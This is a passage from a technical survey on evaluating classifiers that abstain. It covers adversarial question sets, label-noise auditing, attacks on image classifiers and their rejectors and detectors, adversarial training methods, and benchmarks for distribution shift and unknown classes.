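If skilled people have an 80% chance of answering correctly and skilled models have a 50% chance, then μ = 0.3. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the score is about 0.47. It is negative when the models do better than the people.

The penalty for disagreement is mild, since average values of δ on four datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.11, which lowers a score by a tenth at most. Most of the protection against bad questions comes from μ. If the recorded answer is wrong, skilled people appear to fail as well, and their advantage over the models disappears. If a question is so unclear that skill makes no difference, γ is close to zero and everyone has about a 50% chance of answering correctly, so μ is again close to zero.

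Sung and colleagues used 9,347 human responses and ten models to score how adversarial four question sets were. Their own set, AdvQA, scored 0.31, and an older one, TrickMe, scored 0.13. FM2 and Bamboogle scored −0.07 and −0.21, which means they were easier for skilled models than for skilled people, despite their adversarial design. TrickMe was the most adversarial of the four in 2020, but its score then fell sharply. The scores of FM2 and Bamboogle have been negative since 2022. The newest models tested were of the GPT-4 and Llama 3 generation, so AdvQA's score has probably fallen since.

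AdvScore was designed for models that always answer. It gives a model the same score whether its confidence in a wrong answer is 95% or 20%. To adapt the measure for abstention, a tester could compare how often people answer correctly with how often the system answers wrongly instead of abstaining. Human results would also help determine when the system should answer. Refusing questions that people find easy should lower its coverage score, but refusing questions that divide experts may be reasonable.

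### Remedies and their limits

Using several unrelated filtering models spreads the unfairness more evenly, but a filter that keeps only inputs every model gets wrong mostly collects mislabeled ones, as the earlier table shows for two models. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) uses this pattern to find bad labels by auditing items where nearly all models disagree with the recorded label. It estimates that nearly one in ten questions in POPE, a test that asks whether an object appears in a photograph, has a wrong or ambiguous label. One such question asks about a dining table hidden under plates.

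It is better to take an equal number of mistakes from each model and score each model only on the others' mistakes, as when comparing two systems. This still favors models that are not closely related to any of the filters. Phang and colleagues note that using several models also requires more resources and does not remove the excess of disputed labels.

To fix the labels, people should relabel the inputs without seeing the recorded label or any model's answer. Mixing in ordinary inputs keeps them from assuming that every label is suspect. The relabelling also has to become more accurate as classifiers improve. If it catches 90% of wrong labels, a set that was 34% mislabelled ends up about 5% mislabelled, but one that was 67% mislabelled ends up at about 17%.

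Careful review can leave very few inputs. Vasudevan and colleagues compiled a set of 68 images from the obvious mistakes of the top models. If a rejector accepts about 30% of such mistakes, the 95% margin of error on 68 images is around 11 percentage points. Dropping every disputed image also means the set can't test how the rejector handles ambiguous images.

A control set helps show what the filter changed. The tester draws inputs at random from the same source before filtering and gives them the same quality checks and relabelling. If a rejector also refuses many of the control images, it may be reacting to the source or style of the photographs. Ordinary ImageNet images are a weaker control for ImageNet-A, because Hendrycks and colleagues collected their photographs separately and chose them by hand. Checking a control sample also gives an estimate of the label error rate among inputs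 that the filter never flagged. In the audit in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, that rate was 5.4% for POPE and 0.8% for most other kinds of test. Even a well-matched control can't show whether each remaining difference comes from real difficulty or from cues that happen to accompany it.

The models under test should have had no part in the filtering. Phang and colleagues also advise testing a wide range of models. Even a model that was not used for filtering may not be independent of the filtering model, because the two may share an architecture, training data or a pretrained starting point. Testers can check by measuring how strongly the two models' errors correlate on the unfiltered control set. A published test set may end up in the training data of later models, and their confidence would then partly reflect memorized examples. Testers who keep the filtering code can run it on newly collected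 inputs, but the new set will need its own relabelling and control set.

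## Attacks aimed at the classifier and its rejector together

Filtering finds existing mistakes in a collection of images, but an attacker who can alter images can also create new mistakes. Most standard attacks are designed to produce a wrong label, which doesn't help the attacker if the rejector refuses the image.

### Three objectives for a confidence threshold

Let p_k(x) be the probability that the classifier assigns to class k for input x, and let y be the correct class. The rejector accepts an answer when the highest probability is at least τ, a threshold above one half. The attacker may replace x with any x′ within a small distance of it.

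| Attacker's aim | Condition on x′ | Smallest change in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal | max over all k of p_k(x′) < τ | 0.61 |
| A wrong label | max over k ≠ y of p_k(x′) > p_y(x′) | 2.00 |
| A wrong label that the rejector accepts | max over k ≠ y of p_k(x′) ≥ τ | 3.39 |

The last column comes from an imaginary classifier for cats and dogs that computes a single score s and gives "dog" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With τ = 0.8, the system answers "dog" when s is at least 1.39, answers "cat" when s is at most −1.39, and refuses in between. A photograph of a dog starts at s = 2, which gives "dog" a probability of 88%.

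An attack that stops at the first wrong label leaves the score just below 0. Confidence in "cat" is then barely above 50%, so the rejector refuses the image. A tester who used only this attack would conclude that the rejector works, even if the attacker could have changed the score by 3.39 and gotten the label "cat" accepted.

Some attacks, such as PGD, keep altering the image until they have used up the allowed change. With two classes, this is enough to find accepted mistakes, because all the probability taken from the right class goes to the wrong one. With more classes, it may not be enough, because the probability can be split among several wrong classes. Suppose one altered image leaves 2% for the right class and 49% for each of two wrong classes, while another leaves 15% for the right class and 85% for one wrong class. An attack that minimises the probability of the right class selects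 the first image, which the rejector refuses, and misses the second, which the rejector accepts.

The attack that Carlini and Wagner use in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* has a setting for this. The attacker picks a target class t and minimises the squared size of the change plus a constant times

max( max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ ),

where Z_i is the raw score of class i before the softmax. With κ = 0, the attack has no reason to go on once the target class is level with its nearest rival. With a larger κ, it continues until the target leads by κ. For two classes, a lead of 1.39 gives 80% confidence. For ten classes, a lead of 3.58 guarantees 80% however the remaining probability is spread. Someone who tests a rejector with κ = 0 has therefore chosen the altered images that a confidence threshold catches most easily.

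### Attacks that force refusals

In the example, an attacker can force a refusal with less than a fifth of the change needed to cause an accepted mistake. Refusals can still do harm, because an attacker could use them to overload the people who handle refused inputs or to stop a lender from approving good applicants.

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, combined forced refusals with a second kind of damage. Their attack, ACE, lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones, without changing any label. For each image it works as follows:

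1. Find the direction of pixel change that raises the classifier's confidence in its current label.
2. If the label is right, take a step in the opposite direction. If it is wrong, take a step in that direction.
3. If the step changed the label, go back, halve the step and try again, up to 15 times.
4. If every step changes the label, leave the image alone.

Accuracy stays the same by construction, so a company that monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack. The changes to the images can also be very small, because no image has to cross the boundary between two labels.

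Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier, misclassifies 22.3% of them and had an AURC (times 1,000) of 69 before the attack. With full access to the network, ACE raised the AURC to 553 by changing pixels by at most 0.5% of the brightness range, or about 1.3 levels out of 256. At this error rate, ranking the images at random would give about 223, and the worst possible ranking, with every mistake ahead of every right answer, would give about 558. After the attack, almost all of the 20% most confident answers were wrong.

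A change ten times smaller still raised AURC to 292, which is worse than random. But that change is about an eighth of one brightness level, and an ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so the result applies to attackers who can feed numbers directly into the network. Attackers without access to the network did less damage. ACE used ten other networks as stand-ins and obtained only labels from the target, and it raised EfficientNet's AURC to 185 with the 0.5% limit and to 301 with a limit of 5%.

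Averaging several networks helped somewhat. With stand-ins of the same type and the 0.5% limit, AURC rose from 70 to 437 for a single ResNet-50 and from 64 to 279 for a group of five. A trained rejector did not help. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked SelectiveNet on CIFAR-10, using two different networks as its shared body:

| Shared body | Coverage | Selective error before | Selective error after | Highest possible |
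|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 64.8% | 0.12% | 7.96% | 7.98% |
| VGG-16 | 77.8% | 0.67% | 8.29% | 8.30% |

The last column is the overall error rate divided by coverage, which is the selective error when the system accepts all its mistakes. ACE essentially reached this limit. It did slightly more damage by targeting the softmax confidence than the selection head, even though the selection head determines which inputs are refused.

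These figures hold coverage at its pre-attack level, which amounts to resetting the threshold on the attacked images. A deployed system with a fixed threshold would probably refuse many inputs it classifies correctly, and its coverage would fall. A test of forced refusals should therefore fix the threshold in advance and report how many correctly classified inputs the attack causes the system to refuse.

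ACE has two other limits. The attacker must know the correct labels or have another model that predicts them well. ACE also creates no new mistakes, so it can't cause more accepted errors than the classifier already makes. Against a classifier with 99% accuracy, nearly all the damage would be refusals.

### Ten detectors and the attacks that beat them

Early work on detecting altered images shows how much depends on the attacker's objective. A detector is a rejector that tries to recognise altered images, whether or not the classifier labels them correctly. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors from seven recent papers, mostly on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

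The simplest way to attack a classifier and a detector at once is to merge them into one classifier with an extra class. Suppose the classifier has N classes with raw scores Z_1 to Z_N, and the detector outputs a number D that is positive when it flags an image. Carlini and Wagner gave the extra class the score

(D + 1) × (the largest of Z_1 to Z_N).

If the detector flags the image, D + 1 is above 1 and the extra class wins; otherwise, one of the original classes wins. The attacker can run a standard attack on the merged classifier, targeting an incorrect original class. A successful attack produces an image that is mislabeled and passes the detector.

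The table gives results for four of the detectors. The size of a change is the Euclidean distance between the original image and the altered one.

| Detector | Images | Caught when the attacker ignored the detector | Average change needed without the detector, and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra class for altered images | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05, 2.26 |
| A second network that examines the image | MNIST | 98% | 2.05, 2.31 |
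| A second network that reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169, 0.227 |
| Disagreement among randomised copies of the classifier | MNIST | 75% | 2.05, 3.68 |

The targeted attack beat the first two detectors every time, with changes only 10–13% larger, even though both detectors look excellent in the third column. An attacker without full access, who trained a copy of the first system on separate data, succeeded against the original 98% of the time.

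The detector in the last row switches off random parts of the network, runs it repeatedly and flags images on which the outputs vary. It still caught 60% of the images from the merged-classifier attack, because its score varied on a very different scale from the classifier's raw scores and no single setting of the attack balanced the two. Carlini and Wagner then drew several fixed versions of the randomised network and looked for an image that all of them would mislabel in the same way. This succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported that the detector withstands most attacks designed to beat it. On CIFAR-10, the second attack needed changes about five times larger than before, but people still could not see them.

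Other detectors relied on properties of the dataset. One looked for unusual patterns in the directions along which MNIST images vary least. Those directions consist mostly of border pixels, which are nearly always black, and standard attacks brighten them slightly. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged, and CIFAR-10 images lack this cue. Another detector measured how close an image's internal features were to those of training images. By this measure, the altered image was more typical than the original 80% of the time on CIFAR-10.

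One of the ten methods examined whole batches, as a batch rejector would, using a statistical test of whether two sets of images differ. It could not distinguish 100 altered MNIST digits, or even 10,000 altered CIFAR-10 images, from ordinary ones. Each altered image came from a different original, so the batches lacked the repeated or crowded inputs that batch rejectors exploit.

Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone proposing a detector attack it with full knowledge of how it works, on more than one dataset, and report the share of altered images it catches at a 1% false-alarm rate. A detection rate can mislead without the false-alarm rate. On CIFAR-10, the first two detectors caught 70% of altered images, but with 40% false alarms.

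### Training for low confidence on altered images

Adversarial training generates altered images while the classifier is learning and teaches it to label them correctly. The resulting classifier usually resists the kind of change it was trained on, but may fail on larger or different changes. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz et al., 2019) introduced CCAT, which teaches the classifier to give altered images low confidence, whichever label scores highest, so that a rejector can refuse them with a simple threshold.

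Training a classifier to give low confidence on altered images generalizes to new attacks more easily than training it to label them correctly. Ordinary adversarial training requires the right label for every altered image, and training on small changes doesn't teach the classifier how to label large ones. Under CCAT, confidence falls as an image moves away from the original, and it can stay low beyond the distances used in training. CCAT was more accurate than ordinary adversarial training. Although it trained only on images in which every pixel could change by a small fixed amount, it was also more robust to larger changes of this kind, changes concentrated in a few pixels, altered borders around the image, and ordinary corruptions.

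*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* evaluated its method with seven attacks adapted to maximise confidence directly, using up to 5,000 steps and 50 random starting points. Attacks that seek only a wrong label would have made the method look more robust than it is, because it produces low-confidence mistakes, which a threshold removes. The paper reported the worst case across all seven attacks, which matters because different attacks can succeed on different images. If two attacks each produce accepted mistakes on 30% of the images, their combined success rate could be between 30% and 60%.

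CCAT is vulnerable to attacks that force refusals. Its training teaches the classifier to lose confidence in altered images, so an attacker only has to alter an image to get it refused. The rate of accepted mistakes does not include these refusals. Whether they should count as failures depends on how harmful it is to refuse a slightly altered image, which Chen and colleagues later included in their measure of robustness.

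### A benchmark of hardened classifiers

The benchmark by Sournac and colleagues is the fullest recent comparison of adversarially trained classifiers as abstaining systems. They tested seven training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with two network architectures and four schemes for varying the training images, and trained each combination three times. Within a comparison, only the training method and its settings differed. The main attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. Sournac and colleagues relied mostly on AutoAttack, a standard suite of several attacks, and scored the systems by AUGRC, which counts accepted errors as a share of all inputs. They report AUGRC multiplied by 100.

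IKL-AT, which penalises differences between the classifier's outputs for an image and for its altered copy, is one of the methods that gained accuracy but ranked their mistakes worse. On CIFAR-10 with the larger network, it averaged 69.90% accuracy over unaltered and attacked images, compared with 68.05% for plain adversarial training. But its AUGRC, where lower is better, was 8.00, compared with 7.85. Since IKL-AT made fewer mistakes, its higher AUGRC must come from ranking them worse.

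Even the stronger methods had to refuse most attacked images to keep errors low. With one of the four schemes, Sournac and colleagues measured the share of AutoAttack images each system could answer at a selective error of 5%. Coverage was 26% for TRADES-AWP, 23% for IKL-AT and 18% for TRADES-EMFF. A perfect ranking would have allowed coverage of 53% to 58%.

None of the attacks in the evaluation targets the rejection score. AutoAttack and PGD are both designed to cause a wrong label, but they affect confidence very differently. Sournac and colleagues ran PGD as a check, with 20 and with 100 steps. The table averages both attacks' CIFAR-10 results for the larger network over the four schemes. AUROC is again the chance that a wrong answer is scored as more doubtful than a right one.

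| Training method | Test images | Accuracy | AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | Unaltered | 84.5% | 0.85 | 3.2 |
| Plain adversarial training | AutoAttack | 51.6% | 0.97 | 12.5 |
| Plain adversarial training | PGD, 20 steps | 56.5% | 0.76 | 15.5 |
| IKL-AT | Unaltered | 84.0% | 0.79 | 4.2 |
| IKL-AT | AutoAttack | 55.8% | 0.92 | 11.8 |
| IKL-AT | PGD, 20 steps | 60.1% | 0.76 | 13.7 |

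AutoAttack produced more wrong labels than PGD but was a weaker test of the rejector, since its mistakes were easier to spot than the classifier's ordinary mistakes. They were probably easier to spot because AutoAttack only has to change the label, so many of its images end up close to the boundary between two classes. PGD keeps altering the image after the label has changed, which leaves the classifier more confident in the wrong label. Imperfect ranking accounts for only 0.8 of the 12.5 AUGRC under AutoAttack but 6.0 of the 15.5 under PGD, by the formula that splits AUGRC into an accuracy part and a ranking part.

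Which of the two training methods scores better also depends on the attack. When AUGRC (lower is better) is averaged over unaltered and AutoAttack images, plain adversarial training scores 7.85 and IKL-AT scores 8.00. With 20-step PGD in place of AutoAttack, IKL-AT does better, at 8.91 to 9.31. Running PGD for 100 steps barely changes these scores (8.95 to 9.37), so the reversal comes from the attack's objective rather than its number of steps.

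IKL-AT's disadvantage in the main result comes entirely from unaltered images, since it has the lower AUGRC on attacked images even under AutoAttack. With the simplest scheme, IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP have the lowest AUGRC under attack of the six existing methods in Sournac and colleagues' table, although Sournac and colleagues describe them as comparatively weak on this measure. On CIFAR-100 with the larger network, IKL-AT beats plain adversarial training on both average accuracy and AUGRC under all four schemes. Robustness and ranking therefore conflict in only some of the results.

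The seventh method, EV-AT, is the paper's own. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence, e_k, for each class. EV-AT adds 1 to each amount, then divides by the new total to get probabilities. Two images can therefore have the same probabilities but different totals, and a low total means the network has little evidence for any class. During training, an attack searches for the altered image whose evidence differs most from the original's, and the network learns to reduce that difference.

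On CIFAR-10 with the larger network, EV-AT had the best average accuracy (71.84%) and AUGRC (6.52). It also stayed ahead under PGD. Its advantage was less consistent elsewhere. On CIFAR-100 with the larger network and the simplest scheme, IKL-AT was better than EV-AT on both measures. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, plain adversarial training had a lower AUGRC than EV-AT under two of the four schemes.

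EV-AT's training attack disturbs the evidence behind its confidence, but the final tests include no such attack. The results therefore measure performance against an attacker who ignores the rejector. An attacker who targets it could cause more accepted mistakes than the tables show, and the gap could be larger for some methods than for others. A stronger test would look for the most confident wrong answer on each image, as measured by each system's own rejection score. It would also lower confidence on images the classifier still labels correctly, as ACE does. Until someone runs these attacks, the benchmark is better evidence about accuracy under attack than about which system rejects the right inputs.

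### Bird, bicycle or abstain

All the attacks described so far start from an existing image and make a limited change. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest without that limit. Defenders would submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers could submit any image, including a new photograph, a rotated one or a computer-generated one. An attack would succeed if every human judge agreed the image clearly showed a bird and the model answered "bicycle", or the reverse.

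One such mistake would break a defence. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money. Defenders had to publish their code and trained models, so attackers could aim at the rejector as easily as at the classifier. Attackers could also try millions of images on their own computers and submit only one that worked, so the limit of ten submissions a day did not matter.

The judges' agreement, instead of a distance limit, ensures that each image has a correct label, but requiring agreement excludes ambiguous images. Because a single mistake decides the result, the contest would have shown whether accepted mistakes exist and can be found, but not how common they are.

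Models could abstain on any number of attackers' images. To stop them from abstaining on everything, Brown and colleagues required a minimum performance on a private set of ordinary photographs, but they stated the requirement in three different ways: 80% accuracy, abstention on at most 20% of the photographs, and perfect accuracy on 80% of them. A model that answers every photograph and gets 20% wrong would pass the first two versions and fail the third. The third fits the aim of the contest best because it requires 80% coverage with no errors. New entries also had to withstand every attack image submitted so far.

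Before the contest came a warm-up with fixed attacks. The SPSA attack makes small changes to all the pixels, using only the model's outputs to choose them. The spatial attack shifts and rotates the image. The boundary attack starts from an image with the wrong label and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. The project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists these results for birds and bicycles, each measured at 80% coverage:

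| Defence | Date | Ordinary images | Common corruptions | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN (Qin and Uesato) | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRADESv2 (Zhang and Li) | January 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| ResNet trained on birds and bicycles | October 2018 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |

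The two undefended networks were nearly perfect on ordinary images but almost always wrong under SPSA. In a warm-up task, a small network with adversarial training scored 19.6% under SPSA and 0% under the other two attacks.

The perfect entry does not show that a model can avoid all confident mistakes. The boundary test used only 100 images. If the model answered 80 of them without a mistake, its true error rate could still be up to about 3.7%, at 95% confidence. The three attacks were also fixed and known in advance, and Brown and colleagues expected defenders to tailor their models to them. They saw the warm-up mainly as a check that the task was possible. In the full contest, attackers could have studied the winning model and designed new attacks against it.

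It is unclear whether the full contest ever took place. The *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* page describes the December 2019 entry as the latest and says the organisers were checking that result and preparing to launch the contest. It lists no contest entries, broken defences or prizes.

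## Natural distribution shift and unfamiliar classes

Inputs can also become harder to classify without an attacker, because they differ from the training data. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell apes from bears. The correct label for a photograph of a kind of ape missing from the training data is still "ape", but neither label fits a photograph of a meerkat, so the system should refuse to classify it.

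Researchers call a change that leaves the right answers intact *covariate shift*, and the arrival of new classes *semantic shift*. If a classifier has a label for apes but not for meerkats, abstaining on an unfamiliar ape lowers coverage, because a better classifier would have answered correctly, whereas any label it gives a meerkat is wrong. The upper-case letters in the EMNIST experiment and the photographs in ImageNet-A are examples of covariate shift, like the ape, because each has a correct label on the classifier's list.

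### Grading and mixing shifted inputs

A tester can build a covariate-shift test in four steps:

1. Set the rejection threshold on ordinary inputs, and then leave it alone.
2. Take other ordinary inputs and make several versions of each, with a change of increasing strength, such as a wider blur.
3. Check that people can still label the strongest version.
4. Mix each version with unaltered inputs in known shares, and report coverage and selective error separately for each part.

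If a tester applies an artificial change to the same images at every strength, differences in the results between strengths come from the change, not the images. Natural shifts can't be adjusted this way. A tester with scans from five hospitals could rank the hospitals by how much accuracy the classifier loses at each, or by how easily a second model can tell each hospital's scans from those of the training hospital. The two rankings may disagree, because a new scanner can change how every image looks without making any of them harder to classify.

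A risk–coverage curve computed only on shifted inputs can hide the fact that the original confidence threshold no longer works well. Suppose blur lowers the classifier's confidence in every image by the same factor but leaves its answers unchanged. The blurred images keep the same confidence ranking, so their risk–coverage curve doesn't change. But with a threshold set on sharp images, the classifier now refuses many blurred images, including many it labels correctly. If accuracy instead falls while confidence stays high, the same threshold lets mistakes through. Testing shifted inputs with the original threshold reveals both problems.

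By 2022, researchers had built many realistic shifts to test classifiers' accuracy, but they still tested rejectors almost entirely on ordinary data. Jaeger and colleagues list a few exceptions, including a 2020 study by Kamath and colleagues that applied selective classification to question answering under domain shift, where the test questions come from a different source than the training questions.

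Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark, FD-Shifts, to close this gap. It includes tissue images and wildlife photographs from WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in real use. It also includes CIFAR images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Another test uses CIFAR-100, which sorts its classes into broad groups. They trained a classifier to name the group, left one class per group out of training, then tested on the missing classes, which are the equivalent of the unfamiliar ape. For unfamiliar classes, they used images from other datasets and from classes held out of training altogether.

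They compared rejectors from several research fields whose methods had rarely been tested against one another, and scored them by AURC. A plain softmax threshold did best overall. Bungert, one of the authors, later criticised AURC in the paper with Traub that proposed AUGRC.

### The gap from a perfect ranking

A classifier usually makes more mistakes on shifted data, so its selective error would rise even if its rejector worked as well as before. Rabanser and Papernot separate the two effects by comparing a system with a perfect rejector for the same classifier. If the classifier's accuracy is a, the best possible accuracy on answered inputs at coverage c is

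A(c) = 1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a.

A perfect rejector answers all the inputs that the classifier gets right before it answers any others. The gap at coverage c is

Δ(c) = A(c) − (actual accuracy on the answered inputs).

In the ten-input example at the start, the gap at 80% coverage is 12.5 percentage points. Averaging the gap over all coverage levels gives the excess AURC (E-AURC), which is about 0.088 for those ten inputs.

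If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% but the ranking stays perfect, the gap stays at zero. But a large gap does not always mean that someone could build a better rejector, because some inputs are ambiguous and nobody could predict which of them the classifier will get wrong. When Rabanser and Papernot tested the language model Gemma 3 4B on multiple-choice questions, its E-AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest.

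They then measured the gap under shift. It grew with the size of the shift on two moons, an artificial dataset whose two classes form interlocking crescents, and on Camelyon17-WILDS tissue images from a different hospital. For two moons, they sheared the test points sideways, rotated them by 30 degrees, or moved them 1 unit to the right and half a unit down. The gap also grew on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, for which they pooled all 15 kinds of corruption at each of five strengths. They plot these results without giving numerical values for the gap.

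The two-moons result is the weakest of the three as evidence about rejectors. In the standard version of the dataset, moving the upper crescent in this way takes it across the lower crescent's original position, so some test points lie exactly where training points had the other label. A classifier trained on the original data will confidently misclassify these points, and no fixed rejector could detect that the labels have changed. Blurring a photograph of a truck, by contrast, does not change its correct label.

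### Clouds, noise and blur in satellite images

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) applied shifts of graded severity to satellite and aerial images. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight of the encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images. The test images came from four datasets, and each had five grades of artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. The mildest clouds covered about 20% of the pixels and the heaviest covered all of them.

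To test abstention, they refused the 10% of images with the lowest confidence and measured how much accuracy rose on the rest. This gain fell to zero as the shifts grew stronger. It became slightly negative for one encoder under clouds and for three others under sensor noise, where the refused answers were right more often than the accepted ones.

Part of this decline is arithmetic, because the possible gain from refusing images shrinks as accuracy falls. Even a perfect rejector that refuses 10% of the images can raise accuracy from a to at most a/0.9, a gain of a/9. E-AURC is a better guide, but it also depends on accuracy, because a random ranking has an E-AURC of about −a ln a. Dividing E-AURC by that value gives the scale that Heng and Soh used, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one.

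| Test images | Mean accuracy | Largest possible gain from refusing 10% | E-AURC | E-AURC divided by its value for a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 84% | 9.3 points | 0.038 | 0.26 |
| Clouds, grade 3 | 34% | 3.8 points | 0.187 | 0.51 |
| Clouds, grade 5 | 15% | 1.7 points | 0.201 | 0.71 |

The last column is approximate because it uses accuracy averaged over encoders and datasets. It shows that confidence became a much worse guide to mistakes but was still better than chance under the heaviest clouds. The near-zero gain alone would suggest that confidence was useless.

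The strongest grades are also doubtful as tests of covariate shift. A person might not be able to label an image under full cloud cover either, in which case the classifier should abstain. Sensor noise cut accuracy to 8% at the top grade, which is close to guessing. Motion blur is more informative because accuracy was still 47% at the top grade. E-AURC rose from 0.045 to 0.148 across the blur grades, so the ranking got worse under blur too.

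Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by calibration, meaning how closely confidence matched accuracy, on clear images and again at cloud grade 3. The rank correlation between the two orders was only 0.07, so a tester can learn almost nothing about which encoder will be best calibrated under clouds from their calibration on clear images.

### A 10% error target under shift

Some rejectors come with a guaranteed error rate, and a shifted test set can check whether the guarantee still holds. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *SHIFT-JEV* on language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the topic of a news item or the purpose of a bank customer's message. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, three times each and tested every run on nine kinds of shifted data, for a total of 27 tests per model.

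One of their baselines was conformal prediction, which keeps every option whose plausibility passes a cutoff. The cutoff is set so that the right option is kept for 90% of inputs, and the system answers only if exactly one option is left. The table compares this method with two rules that use labelled calibration data to find the loosest threshold certified to keep the error among answered inputs below 10%. The results are averages over the shifted data, with the smaller model first.

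| Rejection rule | Coverage | Selective error | Tests above 10% error, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 53.6%, 73.8% | 24.5%, 12.1% | 14, 9 |
| Top probability with a certified threshold | 43.4%, 55.5% | 16.0%, 7.7% | 15, 5 |
| Learned score with a certified threshold | 37.9%, 55.8% | 6.4%, 4.8% | 5, 3 |

Conformal prediction had a selective error of 24.5% on the smaller model, far above the 10% target, but the method does not guarantee that target. Its 10% limit applies to errors as a share of all inputs, whereas selective error counts only answered inputs. The smaller model answered 53.6% of inputs, so up to 18.7% of its answers could be wrong without violating the guarantee. The corresponding limit for the larger model is 13.6%, and its observed 12.1% is below that. The smaller model's error is above its limit, although averages over nine very different datasets allow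 only a rough comparison. All the rules also assume that the calibration data resemble the test data, and a distribution shift violates that assumption.

The learned score did better than the top probability, even though both used the same method to set the threshold. Saeed and colleagues suggest this is because the number of options varied so much between tasks. A top probability of 60% means something different with 4 options than with 77, and the learned score takes the number of options into account.

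No threshold could have helped the smaller model much on two of the datasets, one of bank messages with 77 possible purposes and the other of financial news with 20 topics. Even among the 5% of answers in which the model was most confident, 30–60% were wrong.

Their full system, SHIFT-JEV, adds further signals and a stricter threshold for inputs that look unfamiliar. At a 5% target, it did not exceed the target in any test on either model, but it answered none of the shifted inputs with the smaller model and 1.4% of them with the larger one. Saeed and colleagues call this result vacuous. A count of the tests in which a system exceeded its target should be reported with coverage, as an error rate should.

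### Images from unknown classes

For unfamiliar classes, the tester needs images that contain none of the classifier's classes. Hendrycks and colleagues, who built ImageNet-A, also built ImageNet-O for this purpose. They started from ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K, and removed the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes. From the rest, they kept 2,000 images that a ResNet-50 trained on 200 classes classified with high confidence. A confidence threshold on that network would therefore tend to accept these images.

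This makes ImageNet-O hard, but mainly for ResNet-50. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested 525 classifiers on it, and all the others did better than ResNet-50. They also objected that the set has only one level of difficulty. Their alternative makes a separate test for each classifier:

1. Take the classes in ImageNet-21K that are not in ImageNet-1K, and remove those that overlap in meaning with a known class, such as "bear" when "brown bear" is known.
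2. Draw 200 images from each remaining class. Use 150 to estimate its difficulty and keep 50 for testing.
3. Score each class by the classifier's average confidence on the 150 images. Higher confidence means that the class is harder to reject.
4. Sort the classes by this score and form every run of 1,000 neighbouring classes.
5. Choose 11 of these runs, evenly spaced from the easiest to the hardest.

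Measuring a class's difficulty on images outside the test set prevents a few unusually hard images from making the whole class count as hard. Average confidence can still be a misleading guide to how many images the system will accept. If half the images in a class get 100% confidence and half get 20%, the average is 60%, the same as in a class where every image gets 60%. With a threshold of 80%, the system accepts half of the first class and none of the second.

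All 525 classifiers got worse as difficulty rose, and at the hardest level they were close to guessing. One of the hardest unknown classes is the viceroy butterfly, which looks almost the same as the monarch, a known class. Every classifier labelled more than half the viceroys as monarchs. Apart from a few such cases, the difficulty of a class varied widely between classifiers, and most unknown classes appeared at each of the 11 levels for at least one classifier.

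The choice of difficulty level also affects which method looks useful. When Galil and colleagues replaced softmax confidence with a score called ODIN on the classifier that did best overall, AUROC improved by 0.4% at the easiest level and 9% at the hardest. Here, AUROC is the chance that a random image from an unknown class gets lower confidence than a random image from a known one.

More accurate classifiers were usually better at rejecting unknown classes. Among the most accurate fifth, however, accuracy predicted this less well (rank correlations of 0.34 to 0.43) than the ability to rank mistakes on known classes did (0.54 to 0.77). Ordinary test images can therefore help a tester choosing between strong classifiers judge how well each will reject unknown classes.

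Because each classifier gets its own test, two classifiers tested at the same difficulty level may be given different classes. The results show how well each one handles classes that are moderately or very hard for it. To find out which classifier is better at refusing a particular set of images, a tester has to run both on that set.

### Known objects in the unknown images

Many images in these test sets contain a known class. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known classes in 20.2% of the ImageNet-O images they checked and in 38.2% of those from Galil and colleagues' benchmark. Removing classes with overlapping names does not solve this, because a photograph of a table knife may also show a plate, which is a known class. The share was much lower in other sets, at 4.9% for OpenImage-O, which people had screened, and 2.5% for a set of plant photographs.

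These images lower the best score a detector can get. A detector that correctly treats them exactly like ordinary images has an AUROC of at most about 0.90 on ImageNet-O and 0.81 on Galil and colleagues' benchmark. The problem is probably worst at the hardest levels of that benchmark, because a class counts as hard when classifiers are confident on it, and a classifier that recognises the plate will be confident. The near-chance scores at the top level may therefore come partly from classifiers that correctly recognised a known object.

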